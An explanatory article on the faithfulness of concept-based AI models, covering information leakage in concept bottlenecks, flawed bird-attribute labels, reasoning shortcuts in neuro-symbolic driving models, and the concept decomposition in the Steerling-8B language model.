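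Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss that penalises variation in a score that its label cannot predict. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the raw score towards 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and random noise added during training makes small remaining differences hard to use. The scores of 2.3 and 4.6 would both move towards 3, and a correction would also use 3. However, f could no longer tell the two species apart unless another concept distinguished them.

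Moreau and colleagues' remedy, f-CBM, directly penalises an estimate of concept-task leakage. It also replaces the fixed weights in f with a learned curve for each concept, because a function that is too simple for the task can cause the concept layer to carry extra information. In their tests on news articles, adding the penalty reduced concept-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18 to 97.97 per cent. On 15 bird species, f-CBM's accuracy was 79.3 per cent, against 66 to 70 per cent for three other bottleneck models, and it leaked slightly less than any of them. With a larger image network, f-CBM was still the most accurate of the four, but the independently trained model leaked less (0.025 against 0.045).

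Moreau and colleagues say that f-CBM is the only one of these models that reliably improves when corrected. They base this on the news articles, where a language model proposed the concepts and an automatic similarity measure supplied their "true" values. The corrections therefore brought the model closer to the output of other software, and the result may not hold for corrections by people. The bird test was also easier than it sounds, because the model received a written description of each bird generated from the bird's labelled attributes. The experiments do show that the penalty reduces the quantity it targets with little loss of accuracy.

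### Low leakage with the wrong concepts

A leakage score describes only the concept scores, which a model may hardly use. Skirzyński and colleagues measured four designs on the robots, in a single training run. An energy-based model had concept-task leakage of 0.0017 and inter-concept leakage of 0.0000, against 0.0523 and 0.0124 for the standard bottleneck. Until someone makes a correction, the energy-based model predicts the robot's type directly from the image, so its concept scores have little to leak because they play no part in the answer. It therefore fails nativeness, and a user would be mistaken to read its concepts as reasons.

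Skirzyński and colleagues also devised a test that needs no estimate of information. They rounded a model's own concept scores to "yes" or "no" and fed them back as if they were corrections. This doesn't change the model's answers about the concepts, so a model that used only those answers would stay just as accurate. Standard bottlenecks trained on correctly labelled concepts lost no accuracy. They also tested "label-free" bottlenecks, which get their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained to match images with text. On one set of concepts, accuracy on the robots selected for correction fell by 11.3 points when the model received its own rounded answers and by 14.7 points when it received the correct ones. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the extra detail in the scores.

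The effect was larger on photographs of 25 bird species. Setting every concept to its true value lowered a label-free bottleneck's accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent, but raised the accuracy of one trained on human annotations from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent. A comparison based only on uncorrected accuracy would therefore favour the label-free model, even though correcting its concepts made it less accurate. The bird figures come from one training run, but a dermatology data set gave a similar contrast over several runs. Full correction there raised accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent with clinicians' concepts and lowered it slightly with label-free ones.

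Label-free models are often post-hoc bottlenecks, in which engineers train a concept layer on top of a fixed image network. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show why the accuracy of such a model is weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful. They replaced the concept layer with random combinations of the network's internal numbers and still obtained competitive accuracy. If the internal state can vary in only m independent ways, m random combinations are usually enough to recover it, because they give m equations in m unknowns. A classifier can in effect solve these equations and predict from the original state. Engineers could label one of the combinations "yellow belly" without changing the model's accuracy.

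Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it minimises the expected error in the concepts on the images the model will be used on. This is narrower than causal faithfulness and closer to the test of interpretation. They identify two causes of failure that do not depend on leakage. The first is a change of setting. For example, a detector that learned "striped" from photographs of furniture may not recognise stripes on feathers. To estimate this risk, they train another classifier to distinguish the two sets of photographs, since the maximum error grows as the sets become easier to tell apart. The second cause is consistent mistakes in automatic labels, such as marking clouds whenever there is sky. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many images, but the concept layer learns consistent ones. Neither fault necessarily adds information about the answer. A detector that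 misses black wings whenever the bird is in shade may reveal less about the species than the true label does, and its concept-task leakage would then be zero.

### What the bird scores respond to

Even the human labels in the original experiment had a flaw of this kind. Annotators often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow received that label, including those whose wings were out of view. A model could therefore identify the species by any means and look up its attributes. Its concept scores would match the labels exactly, so its concept accuracy would be 100 per cent and both leakage measures would be zero.

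Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-wide labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. A model that reported only what was visible should agree with the species-wide labels about that often. The model was supposed to infer the species from the attributes, but the original paper's concept accuracy of nearly 97 per cent suggests that it was partly inferring attributes from the species.

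Saralajew and colleagues also gave each photograph's annotations directly to several classifiers, and the best of them identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. A jointly trained bottleneck in the same study reached 72.6 per cent with species-wide labels, so the named attributes alone, as people recorded them, do not explain the model's accuracy. The difference may still be legitimate, because a single online worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and an image can show degrees of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label omits.

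The researchers limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores alone. The classifier was right 72 per cent of the time when each score could use the whole bird, 43 per cent when each score came from a single patch 33 pixels wide, and 16 per cent with 9-pixel patches. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8 to 90.4 and then 76.2 per cent, because a small patch cannot show a whole wing pattern. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but cut concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent. The researchers caution that changing the image network to limit the patch size may have had other effects.

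Small patches also showed where a score came from. With species-wide labels, the strongest evidence for head concepts lay near the correct part in 80 per cent of cases, but for body concepts in only 18 per cent. The model was often using the head, which is highly distinctive, to score the wings, body and tail. When it learned from the annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts, though results for the tail (8 per cent) and legs (4 per cent) remained poor.

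Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the body part that a concept referred to. This changes the input and reruns the whole model, which is the more demanding of the two operations in the loan example. They tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept internally as a list of numbers but shows the user a single score. Blurring the relevant part lowered that score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases, and the concept scores would have shown a user almost no reason for the change. In a separate test with the annotations of individual photographs, this model identified 67.5 per cent of species, but a classifier that received only the displayed scores identified 52.2 per cent, because the scores left out information contained in the internal lists.

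### The case for letting some information through

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. In practice, concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will fail if it can use only its named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people were reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability, and concludes that a practical model must get the missing information from outside its named concepts, which makes leakage necessary, and that designers should control where it goes.

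He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, both of which require each concept's internal representation to divide into a part C̄ᵢ that holds the concept and a residual part Rᵢ. The first condition, sufficiency, is I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), meaning the residuals together hold everything the photograph X reveals about the species Y beyond the true concepts C. The second, localisation, requires the information that a concept adds about the species to be in C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction changes. "Black wings" would then have the same value for both black-winged species, and a separate residual would carry the 1 bit that distinguishes them. Confirming that the wings are black would not change that residual, so accuracy would stay at 100 per cent.

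To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's errors after every concept is set to its true value. The model can reduce this loss only by using the corrected concepts along with any other information it needs. He hypothesizes that networks will also learn to encode each concept only in its assigned place, because that is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

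His main example is a bird model with only 22 labelled concepts and 500 additional unlabelled values. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, against 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the extra values. Its concept predictions were almost as good, and it responded better to corrections. He compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.01. He asks why this model should not count as interpretable if the independent one does. He thinks critics who call leaky models less interpretable usually don't define "interpretable", so nobody can test their claim.

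The experiment shows that leakage does not always ruin corrections. Results on Skirzyński and colleagues' robots give the argument some further support. When the concept list lacked a general category for foot shape, a concept embedding model was more accurate than the standard bottleneck before correction (85.8 against 77.6 per cent) and after it (87.6 against 85.7), but it did not beat the ordinary network's 88 per cent. The embedding model's internal lists contained information about the shape of unfamiliar feet, but its predictor made little use of it.

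The argument is weaker as a defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This confuses the model's prediction with the bird's actual species, which the concepts cannot fully account for. If f receives only the true content of 22 concepts, those concepts completely account for its predictions, including its many mistakes. The leaky model is right more often, but its 22 concepts no longer fully account for its predictions. The explanation is meant to show how the system reached its decision, and leakage makes it less complete even though the decision is better.

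The comparison of weights shows that the two models rank their most important inputs in much the same way. It doesn't show how much less complete the leaky model's explanations are, because 500 small contributions can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that these small contributions often matter, because the leaky model must have correctly identified at least a quarter of the test birds that the other model got wrong.

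Separating the residual from the concepts is still better than hiding it inside a score labelled "black wings". The labels can then be accurate, and the developer can report the unlabelled part as a residual, as the test of coverage requires. Madsen and colleagues report such a residual for their language model, Steerling-8B. Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on what it is for. A birdwatcher wants the right name and can check it against a field guide, so it matters little if part of the reasoning has no label. A refused borrower needs to know what decided the case, and the loan example showed that even a small residual can reverse a decision. A lender that used 500 unlabelled values alongside 22 named ones would have to tell the applicant at least how much the unlabelled values together affected the decision.

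## A driving model that obeys its rules while confusing its concepts

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network extracts concepts from an image, as in a concept bottleneck, but fixed logical rules derive the answer from them, as in MYCIN. The design appeals to developers of self-driving cars and other systems that must obey safety rules, because the rules apply whatever the network has learned. It works as intended only if the concepts are correctly grounded, so that "pedestrian" in a rule refers to pedestrians on the road.

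Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how grounding can fail with a simplified driving task. A car receives an image from its dashboard camera and must stop or go according to the rule

stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

which means that the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise goes.

### From camera image to decision

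A neural network called the concept extractor first gives each concept a probability. For one image it might output 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The inference layer then applies the rule. DeepProbLog, the best-known system of this kind, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to a given decision:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every combination c from which the rule derives y

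Here x is the image and y the decision. The decision is "go" only when neither hazard is present. DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent, so the probability of "go" is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and the probability of "stop" is 0.92. A decision that contradicts the concepts always gets a probability of zero. Some other systems use the rules only as a penalty during training and so lack this guarantee.

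Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train these systems on images paired only with the correct decision. Training adjusts the extractor until the rule produces the right decisions. Nothing in this training requires a symbol called "pedestrian" to stand for pedestrians, although people tend to assume the symbol has that meaning, as it would in an ordinary program.

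An extractor could, for example, report a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never report a pedestrian. The car would stop exactly when it should. This is a reasoning shortcut. If the car stopped for a woman on a crossing, its explanation would cite a red light that was not there.

That explanation passes most of the tests from the loan example. The rule did derive "stop" from the red-light concept, the explanation correctly predicts the effect of editing that concept, and the decision depends only on the named concepts. But the explanation fails on interpretation. Unlike leakage, this fault can occur even when every concept value is a plain yes or no, with no extra information hidden in a score. It can also make a correction dangerous. If a safety driver truthfully tells the system that there is no red light, the rule no longer derives "stop" and the car drives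 at the woman.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm to a user who needs only correct decisions under unchanged rules. It does matter to anyone who reads the explanations or wants to use the concepts for something else.

### Twenty-seven maps that fit every label

A concept map lists what the extractor reports in each real situation. The two hazards give four situations: neither hazard, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both. In the first, the correct decision is "go", and the rule produces "go" only if the extractor reports neither hazard, so this situation must map to itself. In the other three, the correct decision is "stop", which the rule produces if the extractor reports either hazard or both. Each of these three situations can therefore map to any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is intended and the other 26 are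 shortcuts.

The calculation applies a theorem from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). If M combinations of concepts lead to the same decision, and all of them occur in the data, they multiply the number of maps that fit by M to the power M. If the car also needed a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations of three concepts would lead to "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 maps would fit.

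This count includes only deterministic maps, which always give the same report in the same situation. A model can also divide its probability between reports, so the full number of shortcuts is infinite. The count does not measure how likely training is to end in any particular map.

More images of the same kind do not rule out any of the 27 maps, because that count already assumes that the training data include all four situations with correct labels. A million more pictures of pedestrians would all carry the label "stop", and all 27 maps would get every one right. For the same reason, testing the car's decisions on new images cannot reveal the shortcut while the rule stays the same.

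The maps produce different decisions once the rule changes. Suppose engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. If the extractor reports a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance drives on. To be safe, the extractor must report a pedestrian in both situations that include one. Only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 maps meet this condition, so the other 15 would sometimes fail to stop the ambulance for a pedestrian.

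Suppose annotators mark whether each training image contains a red light, and training makes the extractor match their labels. A pedestrian alone must then map to a report that has no red light but still leads to "stop", so it maps to itself. A red light alone can map to "red light only" or "both", and so can the situation with both hazards. This leaves 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps. In two of them, the extractor fails to report a pedestrian at a red light, so the ambulance would still drive on. Labels for pedestrians would also leave four maps, but these differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present. The ambulance would therefore stop for every pedestrian.

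| Training data | Maps that fit | Maps that would sometimes send the ambulance at a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and go decisions only | 27 | 15 |
| Decisions and red-light labels | 4 | 2 |
| Decisions and pedestrian labels | 4 | 0 |
| Decisions and both kinds of label | 1 | 0 |

### Why correct decisions do not identify the concepts

In statistics, something is identifiable if enough data would determine its true value. The concept extractor is not identifiable from decisions when the rules derive the same decision from several combinations of concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn any map between those combinations. The intended extractor gives the training labels the highest possible probability, but so do others, and nothing in the training favors it. Perfect decisions would imply correct concepts if each decision followed from only one combination, but most tasks have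 far more combinations than decisions.

The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of maps α that the network can learn and that satisfy

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data

minus one for the intended map. Here α(g) is what the extractor reports in situation g, and β is the decision that the rule derives. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues trace the count to four factors: the knowledge in the rules, the training data, the loss and the functions that the network can learn.

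The knowledge determines β. If the answer to a task is 2A + B, where the concepts A and B are each 0 or 1, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so no shortcut exists. If the answer is "A or B", the task has the same 26 shortcuts as the driving rule.

The training data determine which situations the equation must cover. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the 5 can then only be read as 5, which determines the other digits in turn. The added sums help because they contain new combinations, whereas the driving task already includes every combination.

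Designers can use the loss to require more than a correct decision. For example, they can penalise a model if a second network cannot reconstruct the image from its concepts. This discourages the model from reporting pedestrians and red lights identically, but not from consistently swapping them. Reconstructing a whole street scene is also very difficult.

The last factor is which maps the network can learn. If the red-light score could depend only on red lights and the pedestrian score only on pedestrians, only the intended one of the 27 maps would be left. To enforce this, engineers would have to show the network which part of each image contains which object. Driving data rarely include these markings, and software that adds them makes mistakes.

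### Measured on digits and on roads

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested whether trained models take shortcuts in practice. They used DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (a training penalty for breaking the rules) and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with every possible pair in the training data. Among models that fitted the sums almost perfectly, 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog models had learned a shortcut, as had 82.9 per cent of those trained with the semantic loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. For example, a network that receives both digits at once can swap them without changing the sum. When the networks had to process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

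Separate processing did not ensure that the systems recognised the digits correctly when the training data were incomplete. In another experiment, the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. The other two systems scored 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums, but 0.2 and 0.3 on the digits.

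The researchers then used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The entropy penalty in the table encourages a model to use a wider range of concept values. The last row shows a concept bottleneck that learns additional unlabelled concepts and uses learned weights instead of rules.

| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
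|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The concept score of 39.4 reflects more than shortcuts. The model also made many mistakes about actions, and even an extractor trained only on concept labels scored 60.3. The gap of about 21 points better indicates how much the missing labels lowered the score. The pattern of errors does point to shortcuts, because for some actions the extractor gave the same output in every situation. Adding concept labels largely closed the gap but lowered the action score by 3.2 points. The bottleneck did almost as well as DeepProbLog on the actions and much better on the concepts, but nothing guarantees that its actions obey the rules.

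In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced a larger set of tests called rsbench. They concluded that obtaining high-quality concepts was "a far-from-solved problem" for both ordinary neural networks and neuro-symbolic systems.

### Remedies and their costs

Concept labels address the problem most directly, but ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 2.1 million (2²¹) combinations. A flexible network could match the labels on the combinations annotators covered and still be wrong on the rest. Labels can also be wrong. In BDD-OIA, many images of left turns lack labels for the concepts that justify the turn, and training on these labels did not correct the concepts the extractor reported for left turns. Large pretrained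 models could supply labels more cheaply, but they also make mistakes about basic concepts.

Labels worked better in combination with other measures. On the even and odd digits, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's score for the digits at 0.1. Adding the entropy penalty raised it to 88.0, and a reconstruction penalty raised it further to 96.2. With all three, the semantic-loss system reached only 47.2.

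Adding a rule may take much less work than adding labels. For example, engineers could specify that a red and a green light never appear together. The extractor would then break the rule if it classified a pedestrian as a red light in a scene with a green light. This works only if the training data contain such scenes and someone thinks of a suitable rule. Digit addition has no suitable extra rule, because any further constraint would change what addition means.

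Training one extractor on several tasks also reduces the number of possible maps, because a map must fit them all. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained models on a few pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product or both. With sums alone, all three systems scored 0.0 on the digits, and with products alone they scored between 37.6 and 78.1. With both, they scored between 98.3 and 99.8. A second task does not always rule out every wrong map. In the example of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network that also had to predict whether the first digit is larger than the second could still read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 4 and the 2 as 1.

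For the car, the second task could be making correct decisions in emergencies. If the extractor reports hazards the same way in emergencies as at other times, only four maps fit both rules, the same four that pedestrian labels would leave. All four would stop the ambulance for pedestrians. But the developers would need to foresee the emergency rule and collect examples of it, and the explanations might still be wrong about red lights.

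Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need only a handful of concept labels. Their network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The average of the points for a concept's labelled examples becomes its prototype, and an image is more likely to show a concept the closer it lies to that prototype:

P(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²)

Here d_c is the distance from the image's point to the prototype of concept c, and the sum runs over the concepts that exclude one another, such as the ten digits. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on the even and odd digits and from 25 to 94 on Kand-Logic, another artificial task. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, so one labelled example is enough to name the whole cluster. This is plausible for handwritten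 digits, but less so for street scenes with many objects. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report a significant improvement on BDD-OIA.

If developers cannot remove the shortcuts, they can build a model that indicates which concepts are in doubt. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors tend to be very confident even about wrongly grounded concepts. A method called bears trains several extractors, typically five to ten, and rewards them for learning different maps. One might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while both recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights but high confidence for green lights, so annotators can label the doubtful concepts first.

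A single extractor that treats concepts as independent cannot express this kind of doubt. Suppose the input shows that exactly one of two hazards is present but not which one, and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.5. The inference layer will then calculate a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is present, and will give "go" the same probability. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on those already chosen. According to the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues, it matches or improves on bears with a single model. Both methods warn users about wrongly grounded concepts but do not correct them.

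Engineers can sometimes rename the concepts after training. If a model has consistently exchanged pedestrians and red lights, they can swap the two names back, but renaming can't separate the two if the model reports both as red lights. The survey lists ten remedies in all. Researchers have tested four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut.

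### Searching for shortcuts before training

The number of deterministic shortcuts depends on the task and the type of network, so developers can estimate it before training. Rsbench includes a program for this. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) examine whether a task has any shortcuts by treating the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means searching for every assignment of concepts that meets a set of conditions.

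In one of their examples, a network has to assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four outputs, using each digit once. It knows only that the first and last digits add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. The outer outputs can take either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, and each pair can be in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid assignments. If someone reveals that the second output is 1, the third must be 2, and only two assignments remain. (The paper gives four, which is the number if outputs may share a digit.)

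A natural test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts in a valid assignment and check whether the result is still valid. In this example, swapping 1 and 2 gives another valid assignment, which exposes a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes this test, but they also show that a task can pass and still have shortcuts. Their counterexample uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock.

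Suppose, for example, that a network learns the names of traffic-light colours only from the order in which they appear: green, amber, red, then green again. Swapping any two names breaks the order, so the task passes the test. But the order is still correct if the network calls green "amber", amber "red" and red "green".

A complete check must therefore rule out every other assignment. Takemura and colleagues' program does this and, when it finds shortcuts, adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains. The check is coNP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Finding the smallest set of constraints to add is also hard (NP-hard). Takemura and colleagues mostly analyze assignments that keep different concepts distinct, but only 6 of the 27 driving maps do so. The program can also search without this restriction, and developers of a driving model would need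 that option.

### What a proof about "pedestrian" proves

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a system has some property for every input, not just the tested ones. An engineer might want to prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian. Nobody can define a pedestrian exactly in terms of pixels, so neuro-symbolic verification takes the definition from a trained concept extractor, sometimes one supplied by another company. The proof then shows that the car stops whenever this extractor reports a pedestrian.

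For the driving model in this example, that statement is true under all 27 maps. It holds even if the extractor never reports a pedestrian, because the condition then never arises. The same proof would succeed for the ambulance, although under 15 of the maps it would sometimes drive at a pedestrian in an emergency.

To draw a conclusion about people on the road, engineers also need to know how often the extractor misses them. They can measure this only on hand-labelled images, which must include the situations in which the maps differ, such as a pedestrian at a red light. If the extractor misses one pedestrian in a hundred, the proof covers only the other 99.

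## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to predict through labelled concepts

The bird classifier had 112 named concepts and the driving data had 21, and each model did one narrow task. A language model may have to continue a recipe, a proof or a court report, so it needs far more concepts than people could write and label by hand. Guide Labs tried to solve this problem with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to the company's release post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), the model can trace any text it generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data.

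Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steerling uses a method called masked diffusion. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the token it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is full. Madsen and colleagues chose this method partly because it lets them remove words from a prompt and still pass the test of validity.

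### From 14 million tags to 33,732 concepts

Atlas, the company's system for producing concepts, started from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. It split them into 44 million chunks, most a few sentences long. Mistral Small, an openly available language model, then gave each chunk an average of 10 to 15 short tags for features such as topic, purpose and tone. A passage on the rules of a Pokémon game, for example, got "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "informative". After removing repeats, the developers had about 14 million tags.

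The developers turned each tag into a vector representing its meaning and grouped nearby vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" would share a cluster. Mistral Small rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the developers discarded about 17,000 clusters. Mistral Small then wrote a short label and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Another 126 labels came from fixed lists covering tone, references to demographic groups, and categories relevant to alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), bringing the total to 33,732.

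Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts because the vocabulary reflects the sampled documents. The alignment list has only eight entries, although an auditor may care about those most.

A smaller network learned from these examples to assign concepts to new text, then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training data. Mistral Small rated how strongly a sample of the assigned concepts was present, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The average was 3.50 for concepts that came directly from tags but only 2.94 for the network's assignments on unfamiliar text, so Steerling learned from fairly rough labels. Mistral Small had also written the tags and named the clusters, so its ratings could repeat its earlier mistakes. However, people who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small's.

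### Whether people recognise the labels

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w | c) is how often the word w appears in text labelled with concept c, and P(w) is how often it appears overall. If "goalkeeper" made up 1 in 1,000 words in text labelled "football" and 1 in 100,000 overall, its lift would be 100.

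In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for a sample of 100 concepts, without the labels. They named each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55 per cent were 4 or 5, 27 per cent were 3, and 17 per cent were 1 or 2.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well several labels fitted the word lists for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where each label came from. Atlas's labels averaged 3.98, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50. Labels borrowed from concepts with similar vectors averaged only 2.72, and those from neighbouring concepts in a library classification 2.08, so the raters were not approving every plausible phrase.

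This is good evidence that Mistral Small can name a cluster as well as a person can, although 34 concepts are only about 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary. The first phase is less encouraging, because people found no clearly recognisable concept in the words in nearly half of the responses, and a good name cannot make a confused cluster meaningful.

The study also involved only the labelled text, not Steerling, so it cannot show that the variable labelled "football" inside the model represents football. The developers measure this separately, using a score called known concept alignment. They calculate which words a concept's variable promotes most, and Mistral Small rates from 1 to 5 how well those words match the label. Steerling's base model averaged 3.77, where 3 means the words partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do.

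A variable could score well on this measure and still leak. The developers use four measures of interpretability, and none of them tests directly for leakage.

### How the model scores a word

Steerling's main network has 32 layers and produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers for each position. The concept module comes after the last layer. It estimates how active each labelled concept is, from 0 to 1, and multiplies this activation by a vector that belongs to the concept. The sum of these products is the known part, k̂. The module does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learns by itself, and their sum is the unknown part, û. Whatever remains of h is the residual:

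ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives the sum of the three parts. Because it only multiplies and adds, the score of each candidate word splits in the same way:

ℓ = k̂ · W + û · W + ε · W

where W is the list of weights for that word.

Suppose the model must complete "add a pinch of", and that h has only two numbers, (4, 2). If the weights for "salt" are (1, 1), "salt" scores 4 + 2 = 6. If the concept "cooking" has an activation of 0.75 and a vector of (4, 0), it adds (3, 0) to h and 3 points to the score. If the unlabelled concepts add (0.5, 1), they contribute 1.5 points. The residual is the remaining (0.5, 1), which contributes the last 1.5.

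Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

The first, L_LM, measures errors in predicting the masked tokens. L_concept compares the activations with Atlas's labels. Those labels apply to whole chunks, so the program first calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once among the masked tokens:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

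With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The labels do not identify which token expresses the concept, so the model has to learn this in training. L_concept also treats every unlisted concept as absent, even though Atlas records only the concepts it finds and does not confirm that the others are absent.

L_rec trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct labelled concepts do not explain. L_indep penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not carry the same information.

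The developers also used two techniques to make the model depend on its concepts. At the start of training, they replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels, and by halfway through they did this only half the time. Throughout training, they deleted random parts of the residual, which made it an unreliable source of information.

### Why the split is always exact

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the split involves no approximation. The residual guarantees this by definition, because adding the three parts gives

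k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

so the output layer receives exactly the hidden state it would have received without a concept module. In the example, suppose someone changed the vector for "cooking" so that the concept supplied (−10, 7). It would now contribute −3 points, and the residual would become (13.5, −6) and contribute 7.5. With 1.5 from the unlabelled concepts, the total would still be 6.

Anyone could split an ordinary language model's scores this way, using any vectors with any names, as long as the model had the same kind of output layer. Therefore, neither the exact sum nor the exact agreement for edits to its terms is evidence that the concepts matter.

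This makes the result of the nativeness test hard to interpret. Steerling does add up the concept contributions to get its score, as the test requires, but the network has already determined the total. In normal use, the residual cancels any change in those contributions, so the finished model would generate the same words even if someone scrambled its concept detectors. The concepts did have an effect during training, when the deletions from the residual made the other two parts necessary. Their importance in the finished model depends largely on how little the residual contributes.

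*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the company's earlier, stricter design, which had no residual, so the concept module passed only the known and unknown parts to the output layer. Scrambling the detectors would have changed that model's output. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, levelled off at about 31 per cent without a residual and 36 per cent with one, so they kept it. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the other two parts, one of which consists of unlabelled concepts, carry most of the information those tasks need.

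Even without a residual, the concept module would explain only the last step of a prediction, not the 32 layers before it. The module holds about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters. If a user asks for the capital of Chile, the explanation might show that the concept "South American geography" raised the score of "Santiago", but not how the network retrieved the name.

Steerling's other two kinds of explanation cover some of what the concepts leave out. The program uses integrated gradients to show which words in the prompt mattered. This method moves a word's vector in small steps from a blank to the actual word and adds up the effects on the score. Training included blanks and whole words but not the mixtures in between, so this explanation only partly passes the test of validity, although Madsen and colleagues argue that the method stays within what the model saw in training.

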